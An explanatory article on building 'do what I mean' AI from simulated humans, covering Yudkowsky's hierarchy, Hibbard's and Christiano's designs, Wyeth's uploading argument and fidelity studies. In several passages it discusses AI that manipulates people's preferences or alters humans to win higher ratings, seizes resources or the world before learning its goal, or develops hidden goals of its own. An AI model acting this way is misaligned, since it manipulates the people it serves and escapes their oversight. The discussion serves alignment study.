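# Learning what users mean from simulated humans, and the difficulty of verifying what was learned

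## What a "do what I mean" AI is, and why simulated humans are proposed as its teachers

A "do what I mean" (DWIM) AI acts on an explicit model of what its user wants or believes, rather than on the literal wording of a request. Building one is a long-standing aim of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want of them. One proposal is to use simulated humans, which are computed stand-ins for people. Developers would ask them many questions, record the answers, and train the AI to infer from those answers what its real users mean. The hard part is showing that the AI has learned to infer this correctly.

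Suppose a user tells a household robot "tidy my desk" and goes out to lunch. The desk holds two dirty cups, a heap of old envelopes, a packet of cigarettes, and a stack of receipts that the user spent the previous evening sorting for a tax return.

If a user asks a robot to tidy a desk, the robot can satisfy the literal request by tipping everything on the desk into a bin. The user's intent is what the user wanted the request to bring about, which here is a place to work this afternoon, with the receipts still there and in order. The user's later approval differs from both because it depends on what the user can see at the time. If the robot throws away half the receipts and stacks the rest neatly, the user may thank it and only discover the loss when the tax office writes. What would be good for the user is a fourth thing. Throwing away the user's cigarettes might be good for the user, even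 though the user neither asked for it nor meant it, and would be annoyed.

Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, listed six things an AI could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (what a person's behaviour shows they prefer), informed preferences (what they would want if they were rational and had the facts), interests, and values. He thought there might be reasons to limit how far an AI follows people's intentions, however well it understands them, because those intentions can be misinformed or harmful.

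Approval is not on Gabriel's list, but it also calls for caution because people's ratings of finished work are often used in training. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences while dealing with a system, so a system whose only goal is to satisfy expressed preferences can succeed by changing what people want. For example, the robot could clear the desk completely and then praise bare desks until the user came to prefer them. Much of the literature does not distinguish carefully between these ideas. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a review by Smart and colleagues of 94 papers on value alignment, 82% of which treated preferences as a stand-in for values.

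The phrase "do what I mean" (DWIM) comes from Warren Teitelman, who built a facility for the programming language Lisp at Bolt, Beranek and Newman that guessed what a programmer had meant by a mistyped command, corrected it and carried on. Xerox's *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1983) dates the facility to 1968, but Teitelman's *History of Interlisp* (2008) gives 1970.

Language models plausibly understand what people mean by everyday requests, but understanding is only part of the job. One forum post, *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), makes the broader claim that language models have closed the gap between wording and intent, because people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which nobody could do ten years ago. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) starts from the observation that language models seldom ask questions about a request,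 even though requests are often ambiguous. A robot that never asks about the receipts is relying on its guess. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, described an older worry in *Do what I mean vs do what I say*, that a superintelligent AI with a written objective would understand what people want but optimise the written objective anyway, with catastrophic results.

### Six levels of meaning

"Do what I mean" can be a modest requirement or a demanding one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separated six levels of it in *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an article on the reference website Arbital. His running example is a general-purpose AI that carries out limited tasks on request and has been asked to cure a patient's cancer.

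At the lowest level, the machine models the task but not human intentions. It may propose a plan that removes a patient's cancer but kills the patient, and users have to spot and veto that plan.

The next level up is *Do What You Don't Know I Dislike*, in which the machine has background knowledge of some human goals and of which parts of the world people care about. Its model includes the fact that effects on health matter, so it plans to seal the blood vessels it cuts, and users need fewer rounds of questions to reach an acceptable plan. A desk robot at this level would leave alone any paper with figures on it.

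*Do What You Know I Understood* also needs a model of the user's beliefs. The machine compares what the user expects a plan to do with what its own model predicts, and reports any difference. For example, if the user expects to be able to take things back out of the wastebasket tomorrow, but the cleaners will empty it tonight, the machine should tell the user.

The fourth level, *Do What I Know I Mean*, requires a psychological model that predicts how users behave, from which the machine can infer their preferences. In Arbital's example, a machine that has read a dump of online writing guesses that the user wants the cancer cured because they altruistically want the patient to be healthier. At roughly this level, a robot could use the time of year and the order of the stack to work out what the receipts are for.

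*Do What I Don't Know I Mean* is the next level up. The machine extrapolates a few steps from its model of the user and notices when further knowledge might change the user's mind. For example, the user may be about to throw out old notebooks, not knowing that a colleague has just asked for them. According to Arbital, unless people trust the model a lot, the machine should warn the user rather than simply do what it thinks the user would have said.

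Extrapolated volition is at the top. The machine must model what the user (or everyone) would have asked for if they were as smart as the machine, knew more, could weigh arguments better and had reflected more.

Up to the fourth level the user can, in principle, confirm a guess. Ask whether the receipts are for a tax return and the answer is yes or no. On the top two levels the user cannot settle the matter, because the guess concerns what they would think if they knew or understood more than they do. From the fourth level upwards, too, most of the work falls to a detailed model of people, and the data for that model have to come from somewhere. (Arbital also warns about users who stop checking a machine that is nearly always right.)

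### Why ask simulated people

Real people are the obvious source of answers, but they are slow. A person answering one question a minute, eight hours a day, would need nearly six years without a day off to answer a million. A simulated person could answer as fast as the hardware allowed, and many copies could work at once.

Real people's choices also cover only the situations they happen to have been in. Gabriel makes this point about revealed preferences: behaviour gives reliable information only about choices that people meet in real life, which leaves out rare cases such as emergencies, and those may be the ones that matter morally. The real user has one desk and comes home to one result. Developers could show a simulated user the same desk after fifty different tidyings, including one in which the robot put out a small fire with the contents of a coffee cup, and ask about each. Nobody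 loses a receipt in the process. (Arbital does warn that sufficiently detailed models of people might have moral status themselves, in which case "without risk to anyone" would need a second look.)

Simulated humans come in very different kinds. A brain emulation would copy the mechanism of a particular brain by scanning it and running it as a program. Arbital lists this as an open problem called faithful simulation, in which the difficulty is specifying a simulation accurate enough not to be "crazy or psychotic". A learned model of an individual copies only the person's outputs. It is trained on their past words and choices to predict their next ones. A language model playing a user is even easier to make. The developer writes a description of a person and an errand, and the model answers in that character. The important property of all three is fidelity, meaning how closely the simulated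 human's answers match those of the person or population it stands for. People might trust an emulation because of how it was made, if the scan was good enough. The only grounds for trusting a learned model or a language model in character come from comparing its answers with real ones.

In the discussion attached to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described a machine that relies on predicted answers. He started with a machine that consults a human whenever it needs direction. He then modified it to consult the human only with some small probability, and otherwise to predict what the human would have said and act as if the human had said it. He proposed the change because people cannot keep up with every medium- or long-term decision, especially when they need help from other AI systems that require human decisions too. He claimed that the modified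 machine would fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if the original machine would have failed as well. Wrong predictions did not worry him much, because only a very poor predictor would forecast that a user will give an order that predictably gets the user killed.

Yudkowsky replied that a powerful search for plans might find one that the human really would approve, by mistake, and that would kill them. The machine's prediction of the human's approval would then be perfectly accurate, so better simulation wouldn't help. Christiano's claim still holds, strictly speaking, because a machine that consulted the real human would get the same mistaken approval, but the claim is much less reassuring.

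### The route in four parts

The proposal to learn intent from simulated humans breaks into four parts:

1. Obtain simulated humans.
2. Collect their answers to questions about requests and outcomes.
3. Generalise from those answers to a rule for what users mean in new cases. This is the learning step.
4. Act on the rule when a real user makes a real request.

Each part can fail independently. The simulated users may answer unlike real ones. The questions may leave out cigarettes. The learning step may produce a rule that fits every answer and still gets the next desk wrong. In the fourth part, the harm from a bad guess depends on whether the user can undo it. The *DWIM* chapter of the *Interlisp-D Reference Manual* described wrong corrections in Teitelman's system as mostly harmless, because the user could interrupt and undo them. The exception was a correction that set off something destructive,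 though the chapter said this had not yet happened. The entry *DWIM* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, describes such a case, involving a similar feature that Teitelman added to the command interpreter at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. A colleague typed a command to delete his backup files. There were none, so the program interpreted the command as an instruction to delete everything, and he lost half a dozen files before he could stop it.

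Three technical terms apply mostly to the learning step. The first is the *reward model*, a learned function that scores outcomes or replies as the people in its training data would. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to encode the preferences that people demonstrate into a reward function, then adjust the language model's parameters to maximise the reward its output receives. A reward model for desks would give the binned receipts a low score and the orderly stack a high one.

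*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that a reward function could encode any of Gabriel's six targets, depending on how it is learned. A reward function inferred from behaviour follows revealed preferences, while one inferred with corrections for people's cognitive biases comes closer to informed preferences. Training on human feedback makes the target even less clear. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that this technique treats all feedback alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing taste, so a simulated user's fondness for right angles and their horror at losing the receipts enter the data in the same form.

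A *prior* is the weight a learner gives to each hypothesis before it sees any data. Suppose one hypothesis, A, is that users want to keep any papers they have sorted, and another, B, is that they want to keep receipts. After the data D come in, the odds between them are

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

where the last fraction is the prior odds. If every sorted stack in the simulated desks happened to consist of receipts, and every receipt lay in a sorted stack, A and B predict the answers equally well. The middle fraction is then 1, and a million answers leave the odds exactly where the prior put them. The next user has a sorted stack of letters, and whether the letters survive depends on the prior. A prior can also leave a hypothesis out altogether. Shah describes a method that treats the objective people write down as evidence about the true one, and notes that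 if the true objective is not among the candidates, perhaps because it turns on a feature nobody included, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad.

The letters are also a small example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases that arise in use. The shift would be larger if every simulated desk were in an office and the real one were a kitchen table with a child's drawing on it.

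### What verifying the learning step means

Verifying the learning step means showing, before anyone relies on the system, that there is good reason to believe its rule matches what users mean in the cases it will meet, including those the simulated users were never asked about. Checking the fidelity of the simulated humans is a separate task, because the robot could learn B even from perfect copies of real people. Checking that the rule reproduces the answers in the sample is not enough either, since both A and B do.

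Shah first proposed defining a "do what we mean" (DWIM) system as one that optimises a latent variable, which it has to infer, and a "do what we say" system as one that optimises something a person has specified outright. He later called this definition flawed. Many systems optimise a latent variable. The difficulty is that what such a system pursues depends entirely on how that variable is connected to what the system observes, and naming the variable "intent" does not establish that connection.

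In the four-part route, the machine observes answers. Developers can collect more of them, from simulated or real people, and some will expose a bad rule. One question about a stack of letters, for instance, would distinguish A from B. But an answer is only evidence of intent, and sometimes misleading evidence. The user who came back from lunch thanked the robot for a neat half-stack of receipts, and a faithful simulation of that user, shown the same desk, would thank it too.

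## Two designs that take intent from simulated humans

In 2012 Bill Hibbard and Paul Christiano each published a design for an AI that takes its goal from simulated people. Hibbard's AI would show possible futures to a model of every living person and average their ratings. Christiano's AI would aim at whatever one simulated person settled on after thinking for a very long time. Both men stated their designs mathematically, so readers can check which steps follow and which are assumptions. Both designs set the AI's goal as a whole, rather than having a user make requests such as "tidy my desk". Sensible behavior on particular tasks is supposed to follow from that goal.

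### Hibbard's learning agent

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, starts from a circular problem: a safe AI has to know what people value, but only a powerful AI could learn that accurately. Asking people to write down their values would not solve this, because they are bad at it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes an experiment in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces and the researchers sometimes handed them the one they had rejected. Many of the men readily explained why they had preferred it.

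His solution was to split the AI into two agents. A learning agent watches the world and builds a model of it, including the people in it, but never acts. An acting agent then uses the finished model to decide what to do.

The learning agent receives a history h, which is a record of actions and the observations that followed them. It compares all the programs q that might have produced those observations and picks the one that maximises

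P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that program q produces the observations in h, and |q| is the program's length in bits. In Hibbard's example, a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so it produces the sequence 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

The factor 4^(−|q|) is the prior, and it favours short programs. Hibbard used 4 rather than the more usual 2 so that the weights would not add up to more than 1. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so if each has weight 4^(−n), all the n-bit programs together have weight 2^(−n), and the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1.

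With this prior, adding a bit to a program helps only if it makes the history more than four times likelier. Suppose a short program treats whether a user keeps their receipts as a coin toss, and a second program uses ten more bits to encode the rule that the user always keeps them. (A real rule about receipts would need far more than ten bits, but this keeps the numbers small.) If the history contains thirty occasions on which the user kept the receipts, the longer program makes that history 2^30 times likelier, while the prior penalizes its extra length by a factor of 4^10, or 2^20. The longer program is therefore favored by a factor of 2^10, or about a thousand to one. After twenty occasions the two programs would tie, and after nineteen the agent would pick the shorter one.

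The agent also keeps only the best-scoring program. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) compared his design with the proposals in Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and claimed that it follows Russell's advice to leave some probability on every logically possible set of preferences. The prior does this, but the agent acts on a single program. Apart from whatever randomness that program contains, the agent therefore ignores rival accounts of what people want until it next learns a model. If the history fits "keep sorted papers" and "keep receipts" equally well, the agent adopts the rule with the shorter code, even if the difference is a single bit.

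Hibbard proved that the search for the best program always ends. A program that lists the observations in a table, in order, reproduces any history with certainty. If the table takes n bits, its score is 4^(−n), and no program longer than n bits can score higher. The agent therefore needs to test only programs of up to n bits. There are nearly 2^(n+1) of those, and n would be very large for a table of everything humanity did in a year. In 2019 Hibbard described the agent as finitely computable "although not practically computable".

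Another difficulty is that the learning agent's history must include an AI's actions, so that the model shows how people respond to them, but for safety the learning agent itself must not act. Hibbard proposes having many surrogate AIs talk to people while the learning agent watches. Each surrogate talks to one person and never to another surrogate, so none of them, he argued, would build up a model of society that would make it dangerous. Hibbard describes the surrogates as safe and roughly as capable as humans. This is a big assumption, because somebody must already have many safe human-level AIs before the method for making a safe AI can start.

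### What Proposition 2 proves

Proposition 2 in Hibbard's paper applies only to the learning agent. It states that the agent will report its best model accurately and will not take any "unintended instrumental actions". An instrumental action serves a goal indirectly. The standard worry is that an AI told to calculate digits of pi would take over people's computers to calculate more digits.

The proof is short. The quantity the learning agent maximises depends only on the history and the program. The history is complete before the agent computes its answer, so the agent's report cannot change it, and a false report could not raise the score. The agent also does not predict what people will do with its report, so it cannot shape the report to influence them. Hibbard remarked that the result may seem obvious, but thought it worth proving because unintended behaviour is so subtle.

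"Accurately" here means that the report matches the program with the highest score. The proof does not establish whether that program is right about people, which has to be measured. An agent that had seen nineteen occasions with receipts would accurately report a model of a user who doesn't care about receipts. The proof also applies only to an agent that actually carries out the maximisation in the formula. Since nobody can run that search, a working version would have to approximate it, and its builders would need a separate argument that the approximation has no goals of its own. Hibbard said he could offer no proof that the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour.

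### How the modelled people rate futures

To compare possible futures, the acting agent asks every modelled person to rate each one between 0 and 1. The model is partly random, so the same person may answer differently on different runs. The agent averages the ratings from the runs that produce an answer within a reasonable time. For example, suppose a modelled user rates a future at 0.9 in 60% of runs and at 0.4 in 30%, and fails to answer in the remaining 10%. The user's rating is then (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) / 0.9, or about 0.73.

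Hibbard rejected a version of this scheme that asks people in the simulated future how they like it there, because an agent seeking high ratings from future people can get them by altering the people. His own 2001 proposal had a similar flaw. He suggested that AI should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language and use it as a reward, but later conceded that such an AI might alter humans so that they expressed more happiness.

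His answer was to take the ratings from people's past selves. The agent runs two copies of the model, one that has run forward into the possible future and one that contains the person as they were when the learning agent finished its model. The earlier person explores the future world through a simulated audio and video link and gives it a numerical rating. The agent cannot improve its score by changing what people will want, because the people whose ratings count are already fixed. If it performed brain surgery on everyone to make them cheerful, their earlier selves would see the surgery, and most would presumably give that future a lower rating.

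The list of people is fixed for much the same reason. If the agent averaged over everyone who existed in the future, it could raise the average by creating people who are easy to please. If eight billion people rated the world at 0.5, adding eight billion who rated it at 1 would raise the average to 0.75 without helping anyone. Hibbard therefore has the designers write an explicit list of the people alive when the acting agent starts, and only their ratings count.

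To combine the ratings, the agent puts each one through a function f and averages the results:

U = [f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)] / n

Hibbard requires f to be concave, meaning that it keeps rising but more and more slowly, so a gain for someone with a low rating counts for more than an equal gain for someone with a high one. He doesn't name a particular function, but the natural logarithm f(x) = ln(1 + x) meets his conditions. The table shows its effect for three people.

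| Ratings | Plain average | Average of ln(1 + x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.470 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.460 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.14 | 0.647 | 0.472 |

With a plain average, the agent would prefer to make two people very happy and the third miserable, but with the logarithm it prefers 0.6 for everybody. The protection is weak because this f counts a small gain for someone at the very bottom only twice as much as the same gain for someone at the very top. Raising the unlucky person from 0.1 to 0.14 is enough to make the agent prefer the unequal outcome again.

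A more sharply curved function would protect the worst-off better. At the extreme, the agent would consider only the lowest rating. Hibbard examined that rule in connection with the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should be to the greatest benefit of the least well-off. Hibbard thought the rule politically unrealistic, since the agent would help nobody except the least contented. It also fails if one person rates every future at 0, because the lowest rating is then 0 in every future and the agent has no basis for choosing among them. In 2019 Hibbard called the concave function "a hack" and added that there seemed to be no good theoretical answers for human utility values.

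Hibbard admitted two further problems with the ratings. The modelled person looks at a future instead of living in it, and human values don't meet the conditions, such as consistency, that a utility function presupposes. He still concluded that no unintended instrumental action would cause human extinction, because every sane person rates extinction close to the minimum and the agent's utility function will do the same. This follows only if the model represents people accurately and the modelled people can see what they are rating. The second condition is hard to meet because the tour covers a short stretch of time at the end of a possible future, and the acting agent supplies the software that displays it. For example, a modelled user who never opens the drawer where the receipts used to be will rate a tidy office highly.

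Taking ratings from past selves also has drawbacks. People change their minds for good reasons, and children born after the list closes have no say. Hibbard suggested that the agent should regularly relearn its model and people's values, with the people already on the list deciding by consensus who joins it. He acknowledged that letting the agent's goal evolve this way is risky, and that existing proofs that an agent will not alter its own goal do not cover it. Updating also poses a problem for his defence against manipulation, because after the first update the "past selves" are people the agent has already been influencing.

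The design won a prize for the best safety paper at the conference where Hibbard presented it, but he says it was then largely forgotten. The idea of asking models of people about futures they have not lived through has lasted better. Hibbard notes that Russell suggested people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they preferred.

### Christiano's long deliberation

Hibbard's modelled people answer quickly, with the opinions they already hold. Christiano wanted the AI to act on what a person would think after far more reflection than anybody has time for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of approach *indirect normativity*, which means specifying an AI's values as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, rather than writing them down directly.

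In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to turn the idea into a definition precise enough to program, using two components, H and T. H is a mathematical description of one person's brain. It could consist of brain-scan data plus an instruction to search all possible models for one that explains the data, though the search might also return a program that matches the scans but is actually doing something else. T is a mathematical description of an idealised computer with unlimited memory and speed. The definition connects H to T and lets the person work for as long as they like. They can run simulations, create colleagues, study moral philosophy and build better tools for thinking.

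In the discussion under *formalizing value extrapolation*, the post in which he announced the idea, Christiano described a process that ends in a single number, U, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. This differs slightly from the usual summary, in which the person finally produces a utility function that the AI then maximises. The simulated person can affect what the AI does because they have unlimited computing power, which lets them work out how the AI behaves in the real world and make U depend on it. One commenter described this as a trade between the AI, which controls the real world but cares only about U, and the simulated person, who controls U but cares about the real world.

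The simulation serves only to define U, and nobody is supposed to run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the scheme, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number is defined, and anyone can say it is more than a million, even though no computer will ever count the primes one by one. Christiano argued similarly that an AI that can reason as well as people do could be confident, without computing U, that torturing humans would give a low U.

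He wanted to delegate the thinking because he thought people who feel threatened by catastrophe should spend their effort on avoiding death and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. Similarly, he wrote in *Indirect decision theory* that he was not yet convinced that people couldn't delegate the theory of rational choice to an AI. A commenter on the 2012 post compared the plan to fixing global warming by first building a city on the moon and asking its inhabitants to work on the problem.

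Christiano wrote in the abstract that he did not consider his definition an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. In the announcement he wrote, "You wouldn't want to run an AI with the values I lay out". He claimed only that it was, as far as he knew, the first precise specification of a "not terrible" goal, meaning one that an AI could pursue without caveats and without obviously terrible consequences. He thought the advantage of a precise definition was that people could make precise objections to it.

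### Objections to the 2012 version

One of the sharpest objections in the thread is to the claim that an AI could reason about U as well as people can. Suppose the definition contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain-scan data, a short code that identifies the data but cannot in practice be turned back into them. The definition then starts by specifying a brute-force search that recovers the data from the hash. U is the same number as before, and people can still tell that torture would make it low. But an AI that can't break the hash could never work that out from the definition.

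Someone in the thread replied that the AI could notice that humans are good at predicting other humans, and either borrow their methods or ask them. The objector answered that the AI would first need a usable model of a human, and that extracting one from raw brain scans would probably take more computing power than a young AI has. It was also unclear what the AI would ask, since nobody knows how to express "torture" in the terms of the definition. In my desk example, the robot would have to work out that receipts are important from a recording of somebody's neurons. Christiano later listed this worry as a basic concern about the 2012 version.

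An AI is also dangerous before it learns what U favours, because it has a strong reason to collect resources and does not yet care how it gets them. One commenter coined the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for a machine that will be safe once it has understood its goal but may do a great deal of damage first. Another thought that an AI clever enough to see why taking over the world would be useful would be clever enough to do it without destroying anything. That commenter was more worried that an AI starting with a realistic amount of hardware would not manage to do anything at all.

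A commenter pointed out that a simulated person shut in a box for the rest of their life to answer a moral question might go mad, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would first make themselves a very pleasant place to work and some company. The commenter then worried that such a place would offer unlimited ways to put off the question, and that small early choices about it could send the deliberation in quite different directions. Another commenter doubted that one person could found a productive society of simulated colleagues and also keep everyone's values, including their own, from drifting.

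Christiano himself pointed out that a person who finds an infinitely powerful computer will soon conclude that their situation is hypothetical, and may then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. If they decide that hypothetical people matter a lot, or that self-interest is the correct morality, they might direct the AI to look after the simulated population and ignore the people outside.

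*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the design is less neutral than it appears, because whoever builds H has to decide which human features to include. Hunger, for example, makes people less generous and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out, but the capacity for hunger is also part of why people sympathise with others. Every such modelling decision is also a moral one, and a small difference could have large effects after centuries of simulated thought. The post adds that even a reasonable approximation to the right utility function can lead to very different results once a powerful AI optimises it.

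A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, however, preferred Christiano's design to a later rival because it assumes less about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. The simulated person can investigate those questions too. The design still makes some moral assumptions, since it expresses the AI's whole goal as a quantity to maximise. But its defenders can fairly say that it leaves more questions open than a list of values would.

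One further objection cannot be assessed because it has not been published. *an argument against indirect normativity* reports that Christiano agreed it was serious, but its author withheld the details because they involved "basilisks" (blackmail by hypothetical AIs), a topic banned on the forum. Some commenters who thought they had guessed the argument doubted that it applied only to this design. So far, the objection shows only that Christiano was worried.

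### The 2021 version

Christiano returned to the idea in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to tell people truthfully what it knows. The new version replaces the lone thinker and the infinite computer with a chain of people living in the real world, with an AI to protect them. Each person names somebody they would trust to judge better than they can. The natural choice is a version of themselves in the near future who has had a little more time to think. The people at the end of the chain judge how good the outcome is.

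For example, a user might not trust their first impression of a tidied office, but would trust their judgment the next morning, after looking through the drawers. By then, they might prefer to leave the judgment to someone who has finished the tax return.

Christiano gave two reasons for the change. The main one was doubt about whether an AI could reason about U. The 2021 definition relies on answers that should be comparatively easy for an AI to give. Some are ordinary predictions about people, and others are predictions about the future that any AI capable of seizing power would need to make. The minor reason was that the 2012 version depends on the decisions of a person in circumstances unlike anyone's on Earth, who might therefore reach bad conclusions. Christiano wanted the people in the chain to be so much like real people that none of them would suspect they were hypothetical.

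The design still uses simulated humans, because the AI has to predict what each person in the chain would say. But each prediction is about someone in roughly normal conditions, so it is more like the predictions developers can test.

The chain may lead to a person in a future that the AI considers very unlikely, and an AI can be good at seizing power without being able to predict unlikely futures. Christiano proposed delegating only to people very similar to those who will actually exist. It is also unclear how to get an opinion about today's decision from a person at the end of the chain who is busy with their own life. If the AI copies them into a virtual room and explains the situation, they know that they are hypothetical, which recreates the earlier problem. Christiano would ask them only what they want their own future to be like.

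Christiano conceded that this doesn't fully work. People further down the chain may realise that something in their past was a mistake. If they say so, the AI will choose a different course and their world will never come about, so they have a motive to keep quiet. He did not know how to handle this. He thought other proposals for defining values had the same problem, or worse, and that those that seemed to avoid it did so by being vague about what "values" means.

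### Alignment as a form of uploading

Hibbard and Christiano both use simulated people to tell an AI what to do. Cole Wyeth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2025 that the simulated person should be the AI itself. His essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* starts from what he calls an existence proof. A scanned copy of your brain, run at high speed, would be more capable than you and would want almost exactly what you want. Wyeth suspects this is essentially the only way to get a smarter agent that shares a person's goals.

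Wyeth divides the view into two claims, each with a weak and a strong form. *Upload sufficiency* concerns what an emulation would be like. In the weak form, a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original and, for instance, would not let anyone take the original apart for raw materials. In the strong form, an emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with the original. He is confident of the weak form and thinks the strong form holds for some people.

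*Upload necessity* is the more surprising claim. Its weak form is that it is very hard in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with a person unless the agent contains an emulation of that person. Its strong form is that a perfectly aligned agent must be an emulation. Wyeth's example is an AI that learns what its user wants by watching the user's behaviour. It won't need to know details such as how the user bends a wrist when flossing, but to predict what the user would want across an enormous range of tasks, it will need an increasingly accurate model, until the model amounts to a copy of the user.

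If weak necessity is true, it matters for Hibbard's design and for any attempt to derive a general rule from simulated answers. A compact rule such as "users keep receipts" could never capture what a user means, because only the user's own mind would be complex enough. Wyeth writes in his replies to readers that human values may be about as complex as the mind that holds them, so evaluating them exactly more or less requires running the mind. He has no proof, and knows of no airtight argument either way. One apparent counterexample he discusses is that parents care about children who are not copies of them, but he thinks parents partly produce the agreement in values by shaping their children's. Another is that a superintelligence locked in a box could prove theorems for people whose values it doesn't share. He accepts this one, but doesn't think it has much practical use.

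Nobody can scan a human brain in the necessary detail, so Wyeth proposes to learn the emulation by training an AI system to predict a person's actions from the circumstances. This is imitation learning, and he thinks it is unsafe by default when developers use very large neural networks. One reason is Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an alien actress who can predict everything you will do must be cleverer than you. A program can behave like a user by running a simulation of that user once, but to state the probability that the user will keep a stack of letters, it may have to run the simulation many times and count the results. Training rewards good predictions, so it might produce a clever predictor with goals of its own instead of a copy of the user.

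Wyeth's remedy is to make the prediction easier. If the available information fully determines a person's next action, a single run of the simulation predicts it, and the clever actress has no advantage. He would therefore give the learner detailed recordings from the person's brain along with the record of behaviour. The recordings would be fresh at first, but a learner could then cheat by reading off a decision the brain had already made, so they would become more and more out of date during training. He would also train the system from scratch, not from an existing large model, so that if training failed, the resulting system would probably not start out much smarter than a human. He thinks the biggest obstacle is ensuring that the learner has to model only the person and never the outside world, which would require a very carefully controlled setting.

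Several readers replied that a copy of a person is not necessarily safe. One recalled meeting a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and said that a powerful AI faithful to such a person would threaten everybody. *3. Uploading*, an essay on AI and ethics, argues more generally that humans are not aligned with one another, so uploads are not aligned with humans or with other uploads. Wyeth proposed uploading more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent majority could enforce norms as it does now. Another reader feared private servers full of emulations at the mercy of their owners. Wyeth agreed that people should plan for such things, but he did not think anyone could predict what a world of emulations would be like.

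Others doubted that a copy would stay faithful to its original. A person's values change over ten years, and a copy that runs much faster would go through those years sooner and in stranger conditions. Wyeth had written that an emulation would have to keep studying its original just to continue understanding the original's goals. He replied to the readers that people usually endorse the ways their values change. One of them objected that this is mostly a tautology, since whoever does the endorsing already has the new values. The objection is strong for an AI that is supposed to do what its user means, because the user wants the desk tidied according to the user's present wishes, whether or not the copy endorses how its own taste has changed.

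A reader also questioned the metaethics behind the claim that emulation is necessary. If there are facts about how to turn a person's vague and conflicting wishes into definite preferences, an AI could learn and apply them without running the person. An emulation might even do worse, if the person lacked the ability or inclination for the philosophy involved. Wyeth replied that his plan would still work, because once the immediate danger was over, some of the uploads could work the matter out or build an AI that did. With this reply he defends the plan but concedes much of the claim that emulation is the only way.

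Competition is another problem, since a company willing to build minds quite unlike human ones might outpace one that restricts itself to uploads. Wyeth concedes that imitation would probably scale worse than present methods. He hopes that regulation, or a pause in more dangerous research, would give the uploads enough time.

One reader objected on technical grounds that distribution shift has long been a notorious problem in machine learning, and had heard of little progress on it. Wyeth's learned copy would have to behave like the person in situations absent from its training data, and keep learning from them as the person would. Wyeth considers the problem tractable and says that generalisation in neural networks is improving quickly in practice. He is also working on a theory of how systems learn to learn, which he thinks the plan needs, but says he has not made very much progress yet.

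## How closely today's simulated humans match real people

Nobody can yet build the emulation Wyeth wants, or the model of all humanity that Hibbard's learning agent would look for. The simulated humans researchers can test today are mostly language models, either playing a character or fine-tuned on records of people's choices. Researchers measure fidelity by asking the simulation and the person it represents the same questions and comparing the answers.

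People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. Someone who reports "some" confidence in the press on Monday may report "hardly any" two weeks later. Researchers therefore often question people twice and use the agreement between the two sets of answers as a ceiling for the simulation's accuracy. Many report normalised accuracy, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains as the simulation's accuracy divided by the person's own retest accuracy on the same questions. If a simulation matches 60% of a person's answers and the person repeats 80% of them, the normalised accuracy is 75%.

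A simulation can exceed this ceiling. Suppose that each time a user is asked about the old envelopes, they say "keep them" with probability 0.8 and "bin them" with probability 0.2. Two of the user's answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a simulation that always answers "keep them" is right 80% of the time. A simulation can therefore reach a normalised accuracy of 1 and still miss things about a person that a better simulation would predict.

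### Interviews with a thousand people

In 2024 Joon Sung Park, a computer scientist at Stanford, and his colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. They then had it answer questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, as each person would. The model matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

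The team has since rewritten the paper around a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The new version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), compares simulations of 1,052 adults built from different kinds of personal data. Each person told an AI interviewer their life story and views on current issues, and also filled in surveys. The researchers tested the simulations on 150 survey questions, after removing questions that overlapped too closely with the interview. The last column of the table divides each score by the retest score.

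| Where the answers came from | Matched the person's answer | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% |
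| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

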